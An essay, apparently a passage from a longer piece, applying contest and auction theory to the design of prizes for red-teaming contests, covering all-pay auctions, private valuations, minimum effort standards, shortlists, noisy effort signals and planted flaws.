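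The all-pay auction also extracts the whole valuation on average. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, found that even two equal contestants together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth to one of them. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, showed that with three or more there are infinitely many equilibria, all with the same expected total effort. The organiser can therefore run the auction without knowing the number of testers. Unlike the auction, a carefully chosen exponent makes the amount of effort in each contest predictable, which probably matters most to a developer who runs only one.

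### Two testers who are not quite equal

The analysis so far assumes exactly equal valuations. Suppose D and E are the only testers, and D values winning at $9,000 and E at $8,900. The stopping condition still applies, with each tester's own valuation in place of *v*. Since *p* × (1 − *p*) is the same for both, their efforts are in the same ratio as their valuations.

Write *q* for the lower valuation divided by the higher one. The weaker tester's odds are then *q*ʳ to 1. The weaker tester must still win with probability at least 1 − 1/*r*, and rearranging this gives

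*r* ≤ 1 + *q*ʳ

If the exponent *r* is 2, the condition holds only when *q* is 1, so two testers have an equilibrium with definite efforts only if their valuations are identical. E, who values winning $100 less than D does, would expect to lose about $49 by competing, so E would stay out. D would then cut effort to almost nothing, and E would come back in.

The rest of Kawamori's family has the same problem, because every equilibrium with *a* active testers requires each of them to win with probability 1/*a*. They must therefore all value the prize equally.

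A slightly lower exponent again solves the problem. At 1.97, D and E settle on definite efforts that add up to about $8,815. An exponent of 1.9 works for valuations up to 5% apart, and 3/2 works for valuations up to 37% apart. Unless the valuations are as far apart as the exponent allows, each tester would be worse off with any other effort. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that a two-player contest with such an equilibrium has no other, even if the players can randomise. The organiser can therefore guard against small differences in valuation by accepting a little less effort.

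Larger groups are harder to analyse because each tester's decision to take part depends on who else does. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when many contestants have exponents between 1 and 2, deciding whether an equilibrium in definite efforts exists is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Their model allows contestants to have different exponents, so some simpler contests may be easier to analyse. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a large group of unequal testers would reach an equilibrium.

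### Steeper odds for A and B

A's and B's valuations, $10,000 and $6,000, are much further apart. In the all-pay auction, B will never spend more than $6,000. A could win for certain by spending barely more than that, so A's expected payoff must be at least $4,000. Baye and colleagues attribute the solution to Hillman and Riley, who showed that the equilibrium is unique if the three highest valuations all differ.

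In that equilibrium, A is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $6,000, and spends $3,000 on average. B spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, for an average of $1,800. C stays out. The two averages add up to the $4,800 given earlier for the plain all-pay auction.

Neither A nor B can do better by spending a different amount. If B spends *x*, B beats A with probability *x*/6,000. That chance is worth *x* to B, so B breaks even at every amount. If A spends *x*, A wins with probability 0.4 + *x*/10,000. That chance is worth $4,000 + *x* to A, so A keeps $4,000 at every amount.

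With an exponent of 2, the expected total is the same, but the behaviour is simpler. A always spends $3,000, while B spends $3,000 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. B breaks even on average by spending $3,000 and would lose money on average by spending any other positive amount. A's expected payoff is $4,000, and spending a different amount wouldn't raise it. Average efforts, probabilities of winning and expected payoffs match those in the all-pay auction.

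Alcalde and Dahm (2010) showed this more generally in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*. A wide class of contests, including Tullock contests with an exponent of 2 or more, has an equilibrium that matches the all-pay auction in these respects. Raising the exponent above 2 doesn't increase expected effort in these equilibria.

Less steep odds do better with A and B. By the condition above, they have an equilibrium in definite efforts if the exponent is at most about 1.47. At 1.47, A spends $3,202 and B spends $1,921, for a total of $5,123, compared with $3,750 in a plain raffle. At exponents between 1.47 and 2, B sometimes stays out, and A responds by spending less. At 1.6, their total spending averages $4,954.

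When testers value the prize equally, any exponent of 2 or more draws out, on average, as much total effort as the prize is worth to them, so the organiser can hardly make the odds too steep. With A and B, the best exponent depends on how far apart their valuations are. The organiser would have to know that B values winning 60% as much as A does to arrive at 1.47.

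## What is lost when valuations differ and the organiser cannot see them

When valuations are equal, an exponent of 2 reaches the ceiling even if the organiser doesn't know what winning is worth. Kawamori's Proposition 5 shows that no rule can guarantee this when valuations may differ, because every contest success function has at least one set of valuations for which no equilibrium reaches the ceiling.

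### Why no single rule works for every set of valuations

Suppose some rule reached the ceiling whatever the valuations were. Consider first a group in which winning is worth $10,000 to A and less to everyone else. Total effort can equal A's valuation only if A puts in $10,000 worth of effort, the others put in none, and A is certain to win. So the rule must give A the prize at those effort levels.

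Now suppose that winning is worth $20,000 to A and less to everyone else. By the same reasoning, the rule must have an equilibrium in which A spends $20,000 and the others spend nothing. But A could spend $10,000 instead. The rule depends only on efforts, which would then be the same as before, so A would still win for certain and would keep $10,000. Spending $20,000 is therefore not A's best choice, so it can't be an equilibrium.

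The proof works for any two valuations A might have, as long as the other testers value winning less than A does. A given rule can therefore reach the ceiling at no more than one value of A's valuation when A is the keenest tester, and the same is true for B and C. The proof doesn't apply when two testers share the highest valuation, because neither then has to win for certain, so it doesn't rule out the exponent of 2.

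Proposition 5 doesn't give the size of the shortfall, which could be a dollar or nearly everything the organiser could have got. With the $9,900 offer, for example, the organiser gets about half of what was possible if winning is worth $20,000 to A, and nothing if it is worth $9,800, because A declines.

With a single tester, the organiser can at best balance those two risks. Suppose the tester's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10,000, and the organiser keeps the prize if the tester declines. The best threshold is then $5,000. The tester accepts half the time, so effort averages $2,500, half the average valuation. The notes for *CS269I*, a university course on incentives in computer science, give the same result for a seller setting a price for one buyer.

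### Whether the testers can see one another's valuations

Kawamori's assumption that testers know one another's valuations might suit a small circle of professionals who meet in every contest. Among strangers, a more natural assumption is that each tester knows only their own. The two assumptions lead to different answers.

If two testers' valuations are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10,000, the higher valuation averages $6,667, so this is the average ceiling.

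If the testers know each other's valuations, the earlier formulas apply to each pair. Averaged over all pairs, the plain lottery contest elicits $2,046 and the plain all-pay auction $2,778. Some other rule might do better. Kawamori states the problem of finding the rule that maximises average total effort, given the organiser's beliefs about valuations, but leaves it for future research.

Auction theory already solves the case in which each tester knows only their own valuation. The main tool is revenue equivalence, the theorem that two auctions which always pick the same winner raise the same revenue on average. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) applies this theorem to contests by treating each contestant's work as a payment made whether or not they win.

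### How much private valuations cost the organiser

It is easier to work in units of $10,000, so that valuations run from 0 to 1. Take any contest in equilibrium. For a tester with valuation *v*, let *P*(*v*) be the probability of winning and *e*(*v*) the average effort. The expected payoff is

*U*(*v*) = *v* × *P*(*v*) − *e*(*v*)

This tester could always behave like one with a different valuation *z*. They would then win with probability *P*(*z*) and spend *e*(*z*), for a payoff of

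*v* × *P*(*z*) − *e*(*z*) = *U*(*z*) + (*v* − *z*) × *P*(*z*)

A tester with valuation *v* can imitate one with valuation *z*, as A did in the proof above. In equilibrium the tester can't gain by doing this, so *U*(*v*) − *U*(*z*) is at least (*v* − *z*) × *P*(*z*). A tester with valuation *z* can't gain by imitating one with valuation *v* either, so the same difference is at most (*v* − *z*) × *P*(*v*). As *z* approaches *v*, the two limits converge, so the payoff must rise with the valuation at the rate *P*(*v*).

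A tester who values winning at zero spends nothing and has a payoff of zero. Adding up the increases from there gives

*U*(*v*) = ∫ *P*(*z*) d*z*, from 0 to *v*

*e*(*v*) = *v* × *P*(*v*) − ∫ *P*(*z*) d*z*, from 0 to *v*

The right-hand side depends on the contest only through the probabilities of winning, so any two rules under which the same tester wins must elicit the same average effort.

Suppose the tester with the higher valuation always wins. A tester with valuation *v* then wins with probability *v*, the chance that the rival's valuation is lower. Putting *P*(*v*) = *v* into the formula gives *e*(*v*) = *v*² − *v*²/2 = *v*²/2. The average of *v*² is 1/3, so each tester spends 1/6 on average, and the two testers together spend 1/3, or $3,333.

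The all-pay auction achieves this if each tester spends *v*²/2. This is an equilibrium because, if your rival follows this formula and you spend *z*²/2, you win with probability *z*. Your expected payoff is then *v* × *z* − *z*²/2, which is highest when *z* equals *v*. A tester who values winning at $8,000 spends $3,200, wins 80% of the time and expects a net gain of $3,200.

No other contest that always awards its prize can do better. To see why, average the payoff formula over all valuations. The probability *P*(*z*) enters the payoff of every tester with a valuation above *z*, a share of 1 − *z*, so the average payoff is the average of (1 − *v*) × *P*(*v*). Subtracting this from the average of *v* × *P*(*v*) leaves

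average effort = average of (2*v* − 1) × *P*(*v*)

So a win by a tester with valuation *v* adds 2*v* − 1 to the organiser's average total. Auction theorists call this amount the virtual valuation. It rises with *v*, so an organiser who must award the prize does best when the tester with the higher valuation wins. The higher valuation averages 2/3, so the best average total is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Favouring one tester can't raise this total, because the formula holds for each tester separately.

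An organiser who cannot see the valuations therefore loses half of the $6,667 that full knowledge would make possible. That half goes to the testers, who each have an expected payoff of $1,667. None of it is wasted, because the tester who values the prize more always wins.

The organiser is still better off than if the testers knew each other's valuations, in which case the same auction would elicit $2,778. If A values winning at $10,000 and B at $6,000, A spends $3,000 on average when A knows that B values winning less, and $5,000 when A doesn't. B spends $1,800 on average either way. An organiser who runs an all-pay auction without knowing the testers' valuations may therefore get less effort by publishing information that helps them estimate each other's.

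### A minimum standard

The virtual valuation is negative for a tester who values winning at less than $5,000. Letting such a tester win reduces total effort, because a keener tester could then imitate them and still have a chance of winning with less effort. In the best contest, the organiser therefore keeps the prize when both testers value winning at less than $5,000. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, treat the same problem for a seller, who should refuse to sell below a reserve price.

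The organiser can't see valuations, so it has to apply the cut-off through a minimum effort, and the right minimum is $2,500. A tester who values winning at exactly $5,000 wins only if the rival falls short of the minimum, which happens half the time. That chance is worth $2,500, so this tester will spend at most that much. Chawla and colleagues give the general formula, in which the minimum effort is the cut-off valuation times the probability that every rival's valuation is below it.

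Testers whose valuations are above the cut-off now spend *v*²/2 + 1/8, and the others spend nothing. The tester who values winning at $8,000 spends $4,450 instead of $3,200. Average total effort is 5/12, or $4,167, and the organiser keeps the prize in a quarter of contests.

An organiser who confuses the two kinds of cut-off and demands $5,000 of effort will exclude every tester with a valuation below $7,071. Total effort then averages $3,619, which is above the $3,333 with no standard, but half the time nobody earns the prize.

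Misjudging the range of valuations can do more damage. If valuations are measured as fractions of the highest possible one, a cut-off valuation of *c* gives an average total effort of (1 + 3*c*² − 4*c*³)/3, which is more than without a minimum standard as long as *c* is below 3/4. The $2,500 minimum therefore raises average total effort if the highest possible valuation is above about $4,444 and lowers it if the highest is below that. If no tester can value winning at more than $2,500, the minimum elicits no effort.

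Chawla and colleagues mainly study an organiser who cares only about the best entry. Their example is the Netflix prize, which offered a million dollars for an algorithm that beat Netflix's own by 10%. For such an organiser, with two contestants and the same range of valuations, the minimum should be higher, at $3,333. This raises the average effort behind the best entry from $2,500 to $3,333.

### More testers make the information less valuable

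With *n* testers, the ceiling on effort (the highest valuation) averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the plain all-pay auction elicits (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). The organiser therefore gets (*n* − 1)/*n* of the ceiling, which is half with two testers and 90% with ten. The table applies these formulas to valuations between zero and $10,000.

| Testers | Total effort with no minimum | Best minimum effort | Total effort with that minimum | Average ceiling |
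|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $3,333 | $2,500 | $4,167 | $6,667 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $5,313 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $313 | $6,719 | $8,333 |
| 10 | $8,182 | $10 | $8,183 | $9,091 |

The cut-off valuation is $5,000 in every row. The minimum effort falls as the number of testers grows because a tester with that valuation becomes less likely to win. With ten testers, imposing the minimum effort adds about a dollar to expected total effort.

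Adding a third tester elicits more effort than setting the best minimum standard for two. Three testers with no standard spend $5,000 in total, compared with $4,167 for two testers with the best standard. Chawla and colleagues trace this to a result by the economists Bulow and Klemperer, who showed that one more bidder brings in more revenue than knowing the distribution of valuations. It also implies that a plain contest elicits at least (*n* − 1)/*n* of what the best contest would. Both results require the virtual valuation to rise with the valuation itself, as it does here.

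That condition can fail when a few testers have much more to gain than the rest. Chawla and colleagues consider a group in which three-quarters of valuations lie between 1 and 2 and the other quarter between 2 and 3. A tester whose valuation is just below 2 then has a virtual valuation of about 1.67, while one just above 2 has a virtual valuation of only about 1. In such cases the best contest treats a range of efforts as ties. Valuations in a red-teaming contest could easily follow this pattern if most testers want only the cash and a few run consultancies.

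### What the calculation takes for granted

The imitation step requires independent valuations because it assumes that *P*(*z*) is the same whoever does the imitating, which is true only if testers can learn nothing about their rivals' valuations from their own. Valuations in red-teaming are probably related to some extent, because a well-known contest brings every winner more attention. In the extreme case, the common value of D, E and F, the organiser need not lose anything. The losses in the table are therefore probably too large for testers who want similar things from winning and know it.

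The model also assumes linear costs, so a second hour of work is as burdensome and achieves as much as the first. The totals can therefore also measure work done instead of money spent. In the model of Chawla and colleagues, contestants want the same prize but differ in skill, and someone who works twice as fast behaves like someone who values winning twice as much. If returns to extra work diminish, the organiser may do better with several prizes than with one.

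Both the organiser and the testers know the distribution of valuations, but not the valuations themselves. Entry is free, and the number of testers is fixed. If entry were not free, the least keen testers would stay away. Testers may also be able to choose other contests, although Deng and colleagues find that, when valuations are known, organisers competing for entrants can still do best by maximising effort.

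### Asking the testers

Proposition 5 applies only to rules that depend on effort alone, so an organiser can get around it by also asking the testers questions, if they know one another's valuations. Suppose the organiser asks C to name a threshold for A. A wins by spending at least that amount, and otherwise B wins. If A meets the threshold, the organiser pays C a commission of 1% of it. C knows whether winning is worth $10,000 or $20,000 to A, and will name a threshold just below that amount. A can no longer pass for a tester with a lower valuation by spending less, because the organiser learns A's valuation from C.

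The scheme costs the organiser about $100 and elicits almost all of A's valuation, but it is easy to corrupt. Each dollar that C takes off the threshold saves A a dollar and costs C a cent. A could pay C $200 to name a threshold of $1,000, and both would gain.

When each tester knows only their own valuation, the organiser can't raise the maximum average effort by asking them questions. A tester who can imitate someone else's effort can also imitate their answers, so the derivation above covers any combination of questions and efforts. Two testers still provide at most $4,167 of effort on average.

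### Shortlists and qualifying rounds

Organisers can also judge testers from their applications and admit only the best. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the organiser learns every contestant's exact ability at registration, from CVs or competition records. Before registration, the organiser sets the prizes and the shortlist size, knowing only the number of contestants and the distribution of abilities. The organiser then admits the most able contestants.

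This combination of knowledge and ignorance is strange, because an organiser who could see every contestant's ability, and was free to act on it, could make the ablest one an offer like A's and would not need a contest.

The paper's results for effort are also too high to be true. One result is that a shortlist multiplies total effort in proportion to the number of people who register, which would soon exceed the ceiling. The formula for a shortlist of two fails even with eleven registrants whose abilities are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. Under that formula, a contestant with the maximum ability spends 1.73 times what the prize is worth to them. Nobody would do that when they could stay out, so the formula can't describe an equilibrium.

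The same team's *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a year later, notes that earlier shortlist models, including the team's own, often do not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The paper fixes this by having the organiser publish a cut-off score equal to the ability of the best contestant left out. There is then exactly one equilibrium in which all admitted contestants follow the same strategy.

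With linear costs and a single prize, the size of the shortlist now makes no difference to total effort. This follows from revenue equivalence, since the tester who values the prize most wins with or without a shortlist. If ten testers with valuations between zero and $10,000 all compete, they spend $8,182 in total on average. If the organiser admits only the two with the highest valuations, those two spend the same total, because their extra effort exactly offsets the loss of the other eight testers' effort.

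A shortlist does concentrate effort. By the same formulas, the average effort of the keenest of the ten rises from $4,500 to about $5,530 when only two compete. In very large contests the gain approaches one-third. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that a shortlist of two improved the best entry even when the organiser's ratings of contestants were 60% ability and 40% noise.

For red-teaming, a shortlist seems a poor choice unless reviewing submissions is expensive, because it doesn't increase the amount of searching and leaves fewer people to do it. The case for a shortlist is stronger when there are many entries, and Liu and colleagues report that competition on the platforms Kaggle and Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared.

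A qualifying round lets the organiser select testers by their performance instead of their CVs. According to Chawla and colleagues, Moldovanu and Sela compared single contests with two-stage contests, in which the winners of preliminary groups compete in a final. They found that one large contest elicits the most total effort, but that two groups followed by a final are better if the organiser wants the best possible entry and there are enough competitors.

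### Past records

An organiser can learn a lot from a tester's record, but how testers respond depends on how the organiser uses it. If a good record only earns a place on a shortlist, testers have no reason to hide their ability, because doing so could keep them off it. They do have a reason if the organiser uses the record to set a personal threshold or to weight efforts. With a threshold set 1% below the tester's valuation, A expects a profit of $100. If A had a record like B's, the threshold would be $5,940 and A's profit would be $4,060, so doing badly in earlier contests would be worth up to $3,960 to A.

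If testers expect the organiser to use the result of one contest to set the rules of the next, they can cancel out the benefit of what the organiser learns. Suppose the same two testers meet in two contests and their valuations don't change. The organiser still can't get more than twice $4,167 on average. The earlier derivation applies, with *P*(*v*) now standing for the expected number of wins over both contests.

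A tester's public record is more useful to the organiser if the tester built it for a purpose other than the contest. Someone who spent years publishing vulnerabilities to attract clients can't easily pretend to be a beginner. But a public record is better evidence of skill than of how much the tester values the prize.

### Knowing even less

The organiser may not know the distribution of valuations either. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, cite recent work by Che and by Suzdaltsev on auctions in which the seller knows only a summary of that distribution, such as its mean. *Robust Tournaments* itself studies contests in which the organiser is uncertain about luck rather than valuations. All contestants are equally able, each one's result is their effort plus random noise, and the organiser knows only a limit on how spread out the noise can be. The organiser chooses the prizes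 that maximise the lowest possible equilibrium effort.

The answer is to give a prize to everyone except the person who comes last, with a distinct top prize. In a very large contest, the contestant in the middle of the ranking gets about 0.7 times the average prize, and one who beats 99% of the field gets about 4.6 times the average. A single prize is risky because it rewards extra effort only near the top, and with some kinds of noise a little more effort may hardly change who comes first. Drugov and Ryvkin calculate that, under one common assumption about costs, a single prize could lower the guaranteed effort by up to 35.5% with four contestants and 98.9% with ten.

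These figures describe the worst case, for an organiser who plans only for that case. They still conflict with the advice from the model of private valuations, in which a single prize is best and the organiser's ignorance matters less as the number of testers grows. That model assumes that whoever puts in the most effort wins. If luck strongly affects the result and the organiser doesn't know how, adding testers to a contest with one prize can leave the organiser worse off.

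## When the organiser sees vulnerabilities and not effort

All the award rules so far depend on each tester's effort. The organiser of a red-teaming contest sees reports instead, and their number and severity depend on skill and luck as well as effort.

### A diligent tester who finds nothing

Consider again the offer to A, who values winning at $10,000. The organiser can't check A's hours, so A now wins by reporting at least one valid vulnerability. Suppose vulnerabilities turn up at random, on average one for every $5,000 of effort. If A spends *x*, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−*x*/5,000), and A's expected payoff is

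10,000 × (1 − e^(−*x*/5,000)) − *x*

This is highest when A spends $3,466, about a third of the $9,900 that A would spend if the organiser could see effort. At $100 an hour, A works for nearly 35 hours and still has a 50% chance of having nothing to report, in which case the organiser can't tell A from a tester who never started.

Asking for two vulnerabilities backfires, because an extra dollar of effort then never brings A back more than 74 cents, so A spends nothing. If vulnerabilities were easier to find, at one for every $2,000 spent, two would be the best number to ask for. A would then spend $5,085, but would spend nothing if the organiser asked for three. To set the standard well, the organiser has to know how hard vulnerabilities are to find, which is part of what red-teaming is supposed to reveal.

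Luck can discourage effort even more in a contest. Suppose two testers each value winning at $10,000, and a vulnerability again costs $5,000 to find on average. Whoever reports more vulnerabilities wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. One more vulnerability gains a tester at most $5,000, by turning a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and often it changes nothing. Neither tester can profit from working, so both spend nothing. The organiser can give them a reason to start by keeping the prize when nobody reports anything.

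An organiser who pays only for the most severe vulnerability may unintentionally be running a lottery. Suppose every attempted attack costs the same and luck alone determines how severe a flaw it uncovers. Each attempt is then equally likely to be the best one, so a tester who makes 30% of the attempts wins 30% of the time, as in the lottery contest. If A, B and C decide beforehand how many attempts to make, they spend $3,871 in total. The organiser can add randomness through the award rule but can't remove the luck already in the results.

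### Noisy measures of effort

The organiser can do better with a rough measure of effort, such as logs of the queries each tester sent to the model. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) look for the contest that yields the most effort net of the prizes when the organiser sees only a noisy signal of each contestant's effort (*Optimal contest design*). In their main model, the contestants are equally able, may dislike risk, and find each extra hour harder than the last.

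If the noise is small enough, the organiser can use an all-pay contest with a cap to do as well as if there were none. Take the earlier rule for two testers who both value winning at $10,000, under which any effort above $5,000 counts as $5,000. Suppose the organiser's estimate of effort can be wrong by up to $1,000 either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The organiser then lowers the cap to $4,000, the lowest estimate that a tester who spends $5,000 can receive.

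Two testers who each spend $5,000 always reach the cap, and a coin toss decides between them. A tester who spends $4,500 falls short of the cap a quarter of the time, which lowers their chance of winning to 37.5%. They lose $750 on average, while a tester who spends $5,000 breaks even. Spending more than $5,000 doesn't help. The rule works until the errors exceed $2,500 either way. Beyond that, a tester who spends a dollar less loses less than a dollar in expected winnings, so both cut back. If costs rose with the square of effort, the rule would work only for errors up to half that size.

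Contest design can't remove the effect of some kinds of noise. Suppose one estimate in five has nothing to do with effort and the organiser can't tell which. An idle tester then wins 10% of the time, which is worth $1,000. Working has to be worth at least as much, so the organiser can ask each tester for at most $4,000 of effort. Letina and colleagues find that in such cases the best contest has smaller prizes and demands less effort, and that contestants keep some profit.

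A cap also needs a minimum estimate that a diligent tester is sure to reach. Vulnerability counts have no such minimum above zero, because a tester can do any amount of work and find nothing. Letina and colleagues give a rule for two contestants, based on the ratio of their signals, that works even if errors can be of any size, provided that large ones are rare. Query logs might be accurate enough for this rule, although testers could pad them. A count of one or two vulnerabilities is probably too crude.

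When contestants dislike risk, the best contest among *n* of them has *n* − 1 equal prizes, so only one person gets nothing. This insures testers against bad luck while still punishing whoever does least. Drugov and Ryvkin's design also pays everyone except the last contestant, but to guard against the organiser's ignorance about luck. When contestants enjoy risk, Letina and colleagues find that a single prize is best.

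### Thresholds and lotteries in a large crowd

A similar rule works for very large contests. In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, Valvassori Bolgè (2026) studies contests with prizes for a fixed share of entrants, who are equally able and so numerous that no single one affects the outcome. If the organiser can see effort and each extra hour is harder than the last, the organiser gets the most work by setting an effort threshold and drawing lots among everyone who reaches it.

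Suppose 1,000 testers compete for 100 prizes, each worth $1,000 to the winner. If the prizes are drawn by lottery among everyone who clears a threshold, every tester has a 10% chance of winning and will put in $100 worth of work. If the prizes go to the top 100 instead, 100 testers put in $1,000 worth each and the other 900 stay out. The total cost to testers is $100,000 either way. But if a tester's costs rise with the square of hours worked, the lottery yields about 3.2 times as many hours, because no tester works long enough to reach the most costly hours.

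The best rule changes only when luck has a large effect on results. In Valvassori Bolgè's model, a tester's result is their effort multiplied by a random factor. If the logarithm of that factor is normally distributed, the lottery remains best for these 1,000 testers until luck typically multiplies or divides a result by about 2.4. Beyond that point, a lottery would reward effort too weakly, so the organiser should set the threshold high enough that only 100 testers qualify and give each of them a prize. Everyone still takes part, but they work less. If luck typically multiplies or divides results by 4.5, each tester puts in about $58 worth of work and keeps an expected $42.

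In Valvassori Bolgè's model, the case for a lottery is strongest when the organiser can rank entrants accurately, because an accurate ranking would drive most of them away. The British Academy draws lots among research proposals that meet a quality standard, but funders generally defend this practice for the opposite reason, that reviewers can't rank proposals that look equally good.

### When testers choose their own risks

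In these models, luck is outside the contestants' control, but red-teamers control some of theirs. They can try small variations on an attack that already works, or spend the same hours on an idea that will probably fail but might uncover something serious. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. They can add any noise to their results without extra effort, as long as the average stays the same and no result falls below zero.

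Without that choice, a single prize can be a mistake. In an all-pay contest, it leads contestants to vary their effort widely, because only the top result wins anything. If each extra hour is harder than the last, very high effort is especially taxing, and average effort falls. Earlier work by Fang, Noe and Strack found that a single prize then yields the least effort of any division of the money that gives nothing to whoever comes last.

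Testers who can choose how risky their approach is no longer need to randomise how many hours they work. Suppose two testers compete for $10,000 and costs rise with the square of hours worked. Each always does $2,500 worth of work, then picks an approach whose result is equally likely to be anything from worthless to twice the average. With three or more testers and the same kind of costs, average effort doesn't depend on how the organiser divides the money, as long as whoever comes last gets nothing. A single prize yields the most effort if each extra hour costs less than the one before, or if the cost of an extra hour changes direction once.

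The conclusion depends on risky approaches taking no extra work. Kim and colleagues note that if they do take extra work, and each additional hour is harder to put in than the last, a single prize is again the worst choice. If being reliable takes more work, a single prize is the best. Either could be true of red-teaming, since an unfamiliar attack takes preparation, but so does making a familiar one work every time. The theory therefore doesn't settle how many prizes an organiser should offer. A single prize does encourage testers to take long shots, which is a clear attraction for an organiser who cares most about the worst flaw.

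### Paying for discovery

An organiser who wants to know whether a vulnerability exists could ignore effort and choose the prize that gives the best chance of finding it. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this problem as a search for one object, such as a vulnerability. Each of *n* people privately knows what a search would cost them and decides whether to search. A searcher finds the object with probability *q*. If several people find it, the organiser pays the prize *V* to one of them, chosen at random.

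In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a cutoff *c*. Write *F* for the probability that a person's cost is below the cutoff. Somebody finds the object with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ

Because all searchers have the same chance of being the one who gets the prize, each gets it with probability *P* divided by the average number of searchers, *nF*. A person at the cutoff just breaks even, so

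*c* = *V* × *P*/(*nF*)

Suppose two testers each have a search cost equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10,000, and anyone who searches finds the flaw. The prize is $10,000, and finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the organiser. A tester whose cost is at the cutoff for searching wins for certain if the other doesn't search and half the time otherwise, so the cutoff is $6,667. Each tester searches two-thirds of the time, so there is a one-in-nine chance that neither does.

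The organiser could also split the $10,000 into two prizes and pay the second only if both testers find the flaw. The table compares this with a single prize. *Crowdsearch* works out the first two rows, and the last two follow from the same formulas.

| Prizes | Highest cost at which a tester searches | Chance of finding the flaw | Average payout | Organiser's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
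| One of $10,000 | $6,667 | 89% | $8,889 | $8,889 |
| $7,500 and $2,500 | $6,000 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| Two of $5,000 | $5,000 | 75% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| One of $6,667 | $5,000 | 75% | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of prize money, a single prize always gives the best chance of discovery. A tester who finds the flaw can always hope for the first prize, but can win the second only if somebody else finds it too. Moving money to the second prize therefore makes searching less attractive, but it also saves the organiser money. In this example, the saving is worth more than the reduction in the chance of discovery.

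The last row shows that an organiser who can choose the amount does just as well with a smaller single prize as with two prizes. Two prizes help only when the organiser has already fixed the total, perhaps by announcing it.

Inviting more people can make discovery less likely, because each expects more competition. In one of the paper's examples, where most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, the chance of discovery is 31.1% with two people, 29.2% with four and 29.9% with six. An in-house expert who always searches can also make discovery less likely by discouraging outsiders, unless the expert is good enough to make up for it. This problem disappears when the object is hard enough to find, since searchers then seldom lose the prize to one another.

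Even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw. Suppose the prize is $10,000, search costs range from $2,500 to $12,500, and each searcher succeeds half the time. With ten people, the chance of discovery is 48%. As the crowd grows without limit, that chance approaches 80%, because on average only about three people think a search worthwhile. Discovery becomes certain only if some people can search for free or enjoy it enough to offset the cost.

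### Planting a flaw

A tester who looks for an unknown flaw may fail because the flaw doesn't exist or because they don't find it. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024), proposes that organisers also plant a flaw and offer a prize for finding it. The planted flaw certainly exists, and the organiser can make it as easy to find as they like.

In one example, there are two testers with search costs between zero and $10,000, and a real flaw exists half the time. If the flaw exists, a tester who searches finds it half the time. Finding it is worth $20,000 to the organiser, who has $5,000 for prizes. To a tester deciding whether to search, a dollar of prize money for the real flaw is worth at most 25 cents, while a dollar for an easy planted flaw is worth almost a dollar, reduced only by the chance that the other tester finds it too.

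If the organiser offers the whole $5,000 for the real flaw, testers search when their cost is below $1,212. The chance of finding a real flaw is 5.9%, and the organiser gains $882 on average. The organiser does better by offering about $3,404 for the real flaw and $1,596 for a planted one that every searcher finds. Testers then search when their cost is below $2,222. The chance of finding a real flaw rises to 10.5%, and the organiser's average gain rises to $1,111, even though the average payout more than triples to $988.

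To use planted flaws, the organiser needs to know only how search costs are distributed among testers, not each tester's cost. Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted flaw is enough, because money for planted flaws is most effective when it all goes towards the one that is easiest to find. Planting helps when the organiser's budget is too small to attract enough testers otherwise, which in the example means below about $9,400. With more money, the organiser can reach the same result by raising the prize for the real flaw.

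The scheme's weak point is its assumption that a single decision to search covers both flaws. A real tester could find the planted one in an hour, collect $1,596 and stop searching. The scheme makes most sense where most of the effort goes into getting started, for example learning how an unfamiliar agent works, or where finding the planted flaw takes a tester through the parts of the system that the organiser most wants searched. Planting a flaw is also harder in an AI model than in ordinary code, because the organiser may have to train it in without changing anything else.

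Testers would also have to believe that the flaw is there. Before the contest, the organiser could use a notary or publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the organiser can't alter and nobody else can read until the organiser opens it.

If the organiser knows roughly how hard a planted flaw is to find, they can also use the number of people who report it to estimate how many were seriously looking. Gersbach and colleagues suggest first checking the other reports from people who found the flaw, which could help an organiser who receives many bad reports.

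### Why more effort need not mean more discovery

When two testers find the same flaw, both have made an effort, but the organiser learns no more than from one report. Suppose ten testers each have a 20% chance of finding a flaw. At least one of them finds it 89% of the time. On average they send in two valid reports, and more than half of these are duplicates. Ten more testers looking for the same flaw would raise the chance of discovery to 99%. If the newcomers looked for a different flaw, equally hard to find, the twenty together would find 1.8 flaws on average instead of one.

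The prize gives testers little reason to spread out. If only one finder gets the prize, each of the ten testers has an 8.9% chance of winning it but adds only 2.7 percentage points to the chance of discovery, because someone else would usually have found the flaw. Part of each tester's chance of winning therefore comes from reducing the other testers' chances. Organisers can try to correct this by paying for novelty, as some experiments do.

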